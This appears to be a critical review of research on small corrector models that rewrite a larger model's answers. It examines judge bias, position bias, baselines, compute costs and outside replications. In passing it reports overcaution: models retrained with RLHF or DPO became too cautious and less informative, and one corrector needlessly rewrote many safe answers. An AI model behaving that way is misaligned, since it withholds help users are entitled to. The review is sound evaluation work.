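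GPT-4 scored harmlessness slightly higher than people did and helpfulness slightly lower. People's honesty scores were 0.2 points higher than GPT-4's on average. If GPT-4 had a strong stylistic preference that people didn't share, it should have inflated the helpfulness scores too, since style can affect them at least as easily as harmlessness scores.

The comparison also tests for other faults in the judge, including a preference for longer answers or for refusals, as long as the human annotators don't share them. Those annotators were paid, and ordinary users might have liked some of the corrections less, since Chatbot Arena's users judged refusals much more harshly than GPT-4o did.

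### How independent was the human comparison?

"Double-blind" should mean that the annotators didn't know which answer was corrected. Ji and colleagues don't say whether the annotators had seen GPT-4's verdicts. In their other human check, the annotators worked from GPT-4's verdicts and reasoning, and the reported agreement of 80% to 85% between groups of people comes from that check.

Such agreement is easy to reach when everyone starts from the same GPT-4 verdicts. If two groups each left 90% of those verdicts unchanged, and chose independently which ones to change, they would agree on at least 81% of the pairs, whether or not GPT-4 was right. Ties also make agreement easier. If two judges picked wins, ties and losses at random, in the proportions published for Aligner-7B on the harmlessness of GPT-4's answers to HarmfulQA, they would agree on about 52% of the pairs.

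The human and GPT-4 figures for helpfulness are also closer than independent judging would normally produce. Suppose people and GPT-4 chose opposite answers in 20% of pairs, with no bias towards either side. This is a modest assumption, since the annotators for BeaverTails agreed with each other about helpfulness only 62% of the time. Each opposite verdict changes the difference between the two totals by 2, so with *n* comparisons the standard error of the gap is:

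√(0.2 × 2² / n)

With 700 comparisons, this is 3.4 points. The four actual gaps are between 0.9 and 2.1 points, and chance would produce a set of gaps that small only about one time in 18. This is weak evidence that the annotators had seen GPT-4's verdicts. A majority vote among several annotators or a larger sample could also bring the figures closer together.

It's unclear which questions the annotators saw, or how many. Ji and colleagues list DialogSum, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA as the datasets, but all eight GPT-4 figures for helpfulness and harmlessness match the main table's results for HarmfulQA alone. If the human figures cover a wider set of questions, their close agreement with GPT-4's is partly a coincidence. Several of the human figures also can't come from exactly 700 comparisons. For example, no whole number divided by 700 rounds to 23.41%.

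Crowdworkers wrote about a third of Aligner's training corrections, and Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time crowdworkers on the project. If some of them both wrote corrections and judged the results, they too might have favoured answers that followed their own habits and guidelines.

The human comparison also omits Claude 2, which had the largest helpfulness gains with Aligner-7B and has no known connection to GPT-4's style. It covers only the 2B corrector, although the headline figures come from the 7B one. Lou and colleagues report no human check of Stream Aligner's helpfulness and harmlessness.

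### Could the order of the answers matter?

Judge models may also favour an answer because of its position. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists this position bias among the most studied faults in judge models. If the corrected answer always appeared in the same place, position bias could look the same in the results as bias based on authorship.

Suppose a judge decides a share *b* of comparisons purely by position, and that its other verdicts give a net win rate of *d*. If the correction is always in the favoured position, the reported gain is:

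(1 − b) · d + b

If *d* is 20% and *b* is 10%, the result is 28%. If the correction is always in the other position, the last term is subtracted instead of added, and the result is 8%. Shuffling the answers gives 18%, because the verdicts based on position cancel out on average.

Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers before each of MetaAligner's comparisons. Chen, Wei and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted opposite verdicts as a tie. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Lou and colleagues mention shuffling or swapping the answers, which their printed judging instructions label A and B, though they may have done so without reporting it. The human comparison makes a large effect of answer order unlikely for Aligner, provided that the annotators judged independently, but Stream Aligner's results have no such support.

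### How large could the inflation be?

If the human comparison was independent, any inflation is small. Averaging over four models halves the standard error of 3.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.3 points. GPT-4 could have inflated the harmlessness gains by up to about 5 points and the helpfulness gains by up to about 2, or not at all in either case. These ranges include every difference between GPT-4's judgment and the annotators', and GPT-4's role in teaching the corrector is only one possible source.

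If the annotators followed GPT-4's verdicts, the leakage experiments are the best remaining guide to the size of GPT-4's bias. In those experiments, leakage rose roughly in proportion to the teacher's share of the data, and GPT-4 wrote about 56% of Aligner's training corrections. Multiplying the scores for the two pairs that include GPT-4o by 0.56 gives a bias of zero to about 16 points. The upper end assumes that the same version of GPT-4 wrote the corrections and did the judging, and that it was as biased as the average of GPT-4o and Gemini. Subtracting 16 points would reduce Aligner-7B's average gain from 21.9% to about 6% for helpfulness and from 23.8% to about 8% for harmlessness.

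The lower range is more plausible, because the human comparison tested Aligner directly and the upstream models least like GPT-4 didn't gain more. Even the higher range would leave most of Alpaca-7B's 59% gain in harmlessness and about three-quarters of Claude 2's 64% gain in helpfulness. But an inflation of 4 points would erase Llama2-70B-Chat's 3% gain in harmlessness.

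## Do correctors beat the alternatives, and do outside tests agree?

Alternatives to adding a corrector include having the upstream model revise its own answers, retraining that model, and using a program to pick the best of several drafts. Aligner, MetaAligner and Stream Aligner compared their correctors with these alternatives on models from 2023 and 2024, and the correctors usually did better. The few tests by other groups have been less favourable to correctors.

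### Can the upstream model revise its own answers?

Ji and colleagues tried two ways of getting a model to improve its own answer. One used prompts from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. The other, self-critique, had the model look for weaknesses in what it had written. Neither involved any training. These are the net win rates against the original answers, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

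| Upstream model | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +20.0% / +9.7% | +26.6% / +15.3% | +17.5% / +26.9% |
| Alpaca-7B | +20.0% / +24.1% | +30.1% / +14.4% | +36.6% / +58.9% |
| Beaver-7B | +5.0% / +7.7% | +12.8% / −11.6% | +15.4% / +9.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | −0.5% / +27.4% | +15.0% / +11.1% | +17.8% / +19.5% |
| Average | +11.1% / +17.2% | +21.1% / +7.3% | +21.8% / +28.5% |

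(The paper labels the second row Alpaca2-7B, but the Aligner figures in it are the ones for Alpaca-7B.)

On average, self-critique improved helpfulness about as much as Aligner-7B did, but with GPT-4 it did better by 9 points. Aligner-7B's score comes from 1,400 questions, and if self-critique was tested on the same ones, the gap is too large to be sampling error. GPT-4 has far more knowledge than a 7B corrector, so it can probably add more useful information. But GPT-4 was also the judge, and it may have favored its own revisions over another model's.

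Aligner-7B has a clear lead in harmlessness, but much of it comes from the results with Alpaca-7B, which had little safety training and was poorly equipped to detect its own harmful answers. Without Alpaca-7B, Aligner's average lead over the Constitutional AI prompts shrinks from 11 points to less than 4. The prompts did better than Aligner with Llama2-13B-Chat.

Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison for MetaAligner-7B, using Llama2-Chat-70B as the upstream model. These are the gains in win rate against the reference answers, in percentage points (the self-refinement gains follow from the published win rates):

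| Quality judged | Self-refinement | MetaAligner-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | +1.9 | +16.6 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | +7.8 | +14.4 |
| HH-RLHF: humour | +9.9 | +29.1 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following | +13.9 | +31.0 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | +26.2 | +27.0 |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | +22.0 | +31.3 |
| UltraFeedback: helpfulness | +19.9 | +17.0 |

Like self-critique in the Aligner test, self-refinement improved harmlessness much less than helpfulness. Its average gain on UltraFeedback was 20.5 points, compared with 13.1 for MetaAligner-1.1B with the same upstream model. A corrector can therefore be too small to be worth using instead of having the upstream model revise its own answer.

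Self-refinement might have done better with a different prompt. Yang and colleagues gave Llama2-Chat-70B the same editing prompt as MetaAligner, which had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples in that format. They also reported self-refinement's average on UltraFeedback as 55.1%, when it should be 57.8%. The correction cuts MetaAligner's lead from 8.8 points to 6.1.

### Is it better to retrain the upstream model?

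Ji and colleagues retrained Alpaca-7B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without RLHF's separate model of people's preferences. They then compared each retrained model's answers with the original Alpaca-7B's answers after correction by Aligner. The table shows Aligner's net win rates against each retrained model, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second. The columns give the dataset that both Aligner and the retrained models were trained on.

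| Retraining method | Aligner's own dataset | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +23.1% / +0.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| RLHF | +24.4% / +21.9% | +8.7% / +8.8% | +9.6% / +3.4% | +25.5% / +13.1% |
| DPO | +49.1% / +0.1% | +33.3% / +27.0% | +5.6% / +30.9% | +27.2% / +6.1% |

Aligner won every comparison, but on its own dataset it had almost no lead in harmlessness over supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so an operator with access to the weights could have made Alpaca-7B about as harmless by retraining it. Aligner's large lead in helpfulness over DPO is partly due to a fault in the retrained models. Ji and colleagues observed that models retrained with RLHF or DPO tended to become too cautious or add helpful details without recognising the danger.

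The comparison with supervised fine-tuning comes closest to testing Aligner's founding idea, that correcting an answer is easier to learn than writing one. The result supports the idea for helpfulness but not for harmlessness, and even the helpfulness support is weak because the two setups differed in other ways. Ji and colleagues list a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.000001 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.00002 for Aligner. Both went through the data three times, so steps one-twentieth as large may have left the retrained Alpaca-7B undertrained. The 7B and 13B Aligners also start from Llama 2, whereas Alpaca-7B is based on the original Llama. A fairer control would train Llama 2 to answer the questions directly, with the same corrections as targets and the same learning rate.

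Yang and colleagues compared MetaAligner with at least one weak baseline, RLHF. They retrained Llama2-Chat-7B with versions of RLHF, DPO and supervised fine-tuning adapted to several objectives. On HH-RLHF, the original model beat the reference on helpfulness 55.0% of the time. RLHF lowered that rate to 51.2%, while DPO raised it to 64.0% and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 75.0%. MetaAligner-7B's corrections beat the reference 82.0% of the time. Yang and colleagues gave each objective equal weight in RLHF, and they acknowledge that badly chosen weights can seriously harm some objectives.

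Lou and colleagues found that Stream Aligner raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on mathematics by 5.8 points, while DPO raised it by 0.3 and supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 0.5. They also tested proxy-tuning, which shifts the upstream model's word probabilities by the difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version. With Llama3-70B-Instruct as the upstream model, Stream Aligner did better than proxy-tuning at all three sizes of added model. Unlike a corrector, which needs only the upstream model's text, proxy-tuning needs access to its word probabilities.

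### Is it better to choose the best of several answers?

In best-of-N sampling, the upstream model writes N answers to the same question and a scoring model picks one. Ji and colleagues compared Aligner with best-of-5 and best-of-10 on the eight open upstream models. These are Aligner's average net win rates (those for helpfulness and harmlessness combine BeaverTails and HarmfulQA):

| Quality | Against best-of-5 | Against best-of-10 |
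|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +13.4% | +15.5% |
| Harmlessness | +15.9% | +16.8% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | +19.8% | +21.6% |

These results suggest that something was wrong with the selection. Aligner's lead grew on average for every quality tested, including empathy and summaries, when the best answer was chosen from ten instead of five. It should not have grown, because choosing from ten should work at least as well as choosing from five. On truthfulness, Aligner's lead over ordinary, unselected answers from the same eight models was only 5% to 8%, depending on the corrector's size, so the best-of-5 answers seem to have been less truthful than the unselected ones. A poor scoring model would explain both results, but Ji and colleagues don't name the one they used.

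Aligner's lead was even larger against beam search, which keeps several partly written answers and extends the most probable ones. The lead averaged 25.9% for helpfulness and 20.1% for harmlessness. But beam search is a weak baseline, because probable text isn't necessarily helpful or safe.

### What does each option cost?

None of these comparisons matched the methods on computation per answer. The table roughly estimates that computation, assuming that computation per word is proportional to model size and that all answers are equally long. One unit is the computation a 7B model uses to write one answer.

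| Method | 7B upstream model | 70B upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| Original or retrained model | 1 | 10 |
| Upstream model with a 7B corrector | 2 | 11 |
| Upstream model revising its answer once | 2 | 20 |
| Best-of-5 | 5 | 50 |

If the corrector was the 7B version, Aligner used about twice as much computation per answer as the retrained versions of Alpaca-7B that it beat. It used less than half as much as best-of-5, so extra computation doesn't explain its win there. But best-of-5 can generate its five drafts at the same time, while a corrector like Aligner has to wait for the first draft to finish.

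Yang and colleagues state that MetaAligner-7B uses a tenth of the inference compute of self-refinement with Llama2-Chat-70B. That is true of the revision step alone, but drafting and revising together take 11 units of compute with MetaAligner-7B and 20 with self-refinement, so the saving is 45%, not 90%.

The table leaves out the time a corrector takes to read the conversation. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, but a separate corrector can't use the upstream model's stored results. It has to process the whole conversation again, which is slow if the conversation is long. Campbell and colleagues avoid this with corrective add-ons that run on the upstream model itself and reuse its stored results. An earlier study they cite found that this reuse could make short outputs up to 30 times faster. But the operator needs the upstream model's weights,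 so customers of a closed model can't use the method.

Correctors save little on training if the upstream model is small. According to Ji and colleagues, DPO on a 7B model takes only 1.125 times the resources of training Aligner-7B, and RLHF takes 2.25 times. Yang and colleagues recorded 243 GPU hours for MetaAligner-7B and 247 for supervised fine-tuning of Llama2-Chat-7B. Their headline saving of 93.63% compares the 1.1B corrector, at 120 hours, with multi-objective RLHF, at 1,892. Correctors save much more if the upstream model is large or if several upstream models share one corrector.

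When a corrector serves only one model, heavy use eventually cancels the computation saved in training. As a rule of thumb, training on a piece of text takes about three times the computation of running the model on it. Three training passes through 50,000 examples therefore take as much computation as generating about 450,000 answers with the same model. Supervised fine-tuning of a 70B model takes ten times the computation of training a 7B corrector on the same data, and the difference equals about 4 million corrections. Beyond that number, retraining would have taken less computation, provided that it worked as well. For a 7B upstream model, retraining takes less from the first correction.

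### Can corrected answers become training data?

An operator can also use a corrector once, to produce training data, and then remove it. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three models on answers that Aligner had corrected, they took the questions from Aligner's own training set. They also tried RLHF and DPO, in which the models learned to prefer each corrected answer to the original. These are the net win rates against the same models before training, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA (Alpaca2 is Llama 2 trained on Alpaca's instructions):

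| Model | Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Supervised fine-tuning | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B | Supervised fine-tuning | +8.2% | +61.6% |

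Supervised fine-tuning improved both helpfulness and harmlessness in all three models. For Alpaca-7B, it improved harmlessness slightly more than attaching Aligner-7B did (63.7% against 58.9%), and it added no computation when the model runs. But it improved helpfulness less than half as much (14.0% against 36.6%). Training on corrected answers therefore looks like the better choice for an operator who can change the weights and cares mainly about safety.

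RLHF and DPO made Alpaca-7B much less helpful. Ji and colleagues attribute this to cautious answers that contained less information, and suggest that learning from preferences introduces more noise than direct imitation. Another possible reason is that caution was the most consistent difference between the corrected and original answers. Training a model to prefer the corrected answers can make it more cautious than any of them, whereas training it to imitate them doesn't push it beyond their level of caution.

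According to a note under the results table, Alpaca-7B wrote all the original answers in this experiment, so the 13B and 70B models learned from corrected versions of a smaller model's answers rather than their own. Ji and colleagues nevertheless present the experiment as a weak model helping a strong one to improve on its own answers. The note also lists Aligner-7B as the corrector throughout, while the table lists Aligner-13B for the 70B model. The results show that such data can make a large model safer, but the experiment doesn't test whether a corrector can find and fix the mistakes of a model ten times its size.

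In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues corrected the upstream model's own answers. They trained Alpaca2-7B for three rounds, each time on new pairs of original and corrected answers, and report that safety improved while helpfulness rose in every round. Three rounds of ordinary RLHF or DPO raised only helpfulness and left the answers unsafe. The table shows the opposite for Alpaca-7B, where RLHF and DPO sharply lowered helpfulness and sharply raised harmlessness. Ji and colleagues don't explain the difference.

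### What did other groups find?

The most detailed outside test is the one in which Chen and colleagues found no benefit from MetaAligner. They also tested Aligner, another rival to their own corrector, DiffPO, on the same four Llama 3 and Mistral models. GPT-4 judged the answers on MT-Bench (from 1 to 10) and AlpacaEval (as a length-controlled win rate), while the reward model ArmoRM scored helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF prompts. These are the averages over the four upstream models:

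| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 6.28 | 28.0% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| DPO | 6.42 | 36.0% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Best-of-4 | 6.57 | 37.1% | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Aligner | 4.60 | 25.0% | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| MetaAligner | 4.19 | 17.9% | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| DiffPO-8B | 6.97 | 35.8% | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| DiffPO-9B | 7.33 | 52.7% | 0.71 | 0.98 |

Aligner made answers slightly more harmless on average, and it beat DPO on harmlessness with all four upstream models. It barely changed helpfulness on the HH-RLHF prompts. On ordinary instructions, it lowered the MT-Bench score by 1.7 points and the AlpacaEval win rate by 3 points. Ji and colleagues, however, had reported MT-Bench gains for all eleven of their upstream models, and the community entry for GPT-4 Turbo showed a gain on AlpacaEval.

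The two alternatives also did much better here than in Ji and colleagues' tests. DPO and best-of-4 both raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8 or 9 points, while Aligner lowered it. Best-of-4 used ArmoRM to choose answers, which gives it an unfair advantage on the two HH-RLHF scores but not on the benchmarks GPT-4 judged. Its better results here support the suspicion that Ji and colleagues' best-of-N used a poor scoring model.

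The MT-Bench results may conflict partly because of the benchmark's format. Each question has a follow-up, and Ji and colleagues list multi-turn conversations among the challenges left for future work. If Aligner had left the first replies as good as before, the average score for the second replies would have had to fall to about 2.9 to produce the result. A score that low suggests that the first replies got worse too, or that Aligner was running with the wrong settings. Aligner's age may also matter, since it is built on Llama 2 and the first Gemma models but was rewriting answers from the newer Llama 3 in this test.

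DiffPO's results show how much the corrector's underlying model matters. When DiffPO-8B, which is built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, corrected that same model's answers, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 36.8% to 36.4%. DiffPO-9B, built on the stronger Gemma 2, raised it to 55.8%. Much of DiffPO-9B's lead over Aligner may therefore come from Gemma 2 rather than from a better correction method.

Chen and colleagues had an incentive to make Aligner and MetaAligner look bad, just as Ji and colleagues had little reason to tune DPO or best-of-N carefully. Aligner still averaged higher than DiffPO-8B on harmlessness, which makes that result more credible. The fall on MT-Bench needs confirmation from a group that isn't promoting its own corrector. Chen and colleagues didn't have people rate the answers either.

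A second comparison seems to copy Aligner's published results rather than test it independently. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* lists Aligner as a baseline for its own method, AlignX, and reports fewer safety violations for Aligner. Its figures for Aligner, 25.40, 7.20 and 3.90, exactly match the gains that Ji and colleagues published for Llama2-7B-Chat with Aligner-2B, in helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails and in truthfulness on TruthfulQA. The AlignX paper also appears to present the 7.20 gain in harmlessness, where higher is better, as a rate of safety violations, where lower is better.

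Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, tested whether correctors can tell harmful answers from safe ones. Their framework uses Llama and Mixtral models and three reward models as judges instead of GPT-4. When the researchers asked Aligner whether an answer was harmful, it nearly always rewrote the answer instead of replying yes or no. They therefore counted an answer as judged safe if Aligner's output closely resembled it, and as judged harmful otherwise.

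They did the same with the ethical corrector from the design by Ngweta and colleagues, which changed far too many answers. It caught up to 98.7% of the harmful answers, but its precision, the share of substantially rewritten answers that were harmful, was between 17.5% and 60% on several tests. Comparing whole answers can miss this fault if the judge likes the new wording, but each needless rewrite uses computation and may introduce a mistake.

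Yang, Mi and colleagues tested a corrector with the most recent upstream models, but their paper shares an author with Aligner, so the test isn't independent. The corrector revised AI agents' thoughts before the agents acted. Across all the tasks, it raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's completion score by 17.7 points and its safety score by 3.2. With Kimi K3, completion rose by only 2.8 points, and safety stayed at 99.4%.
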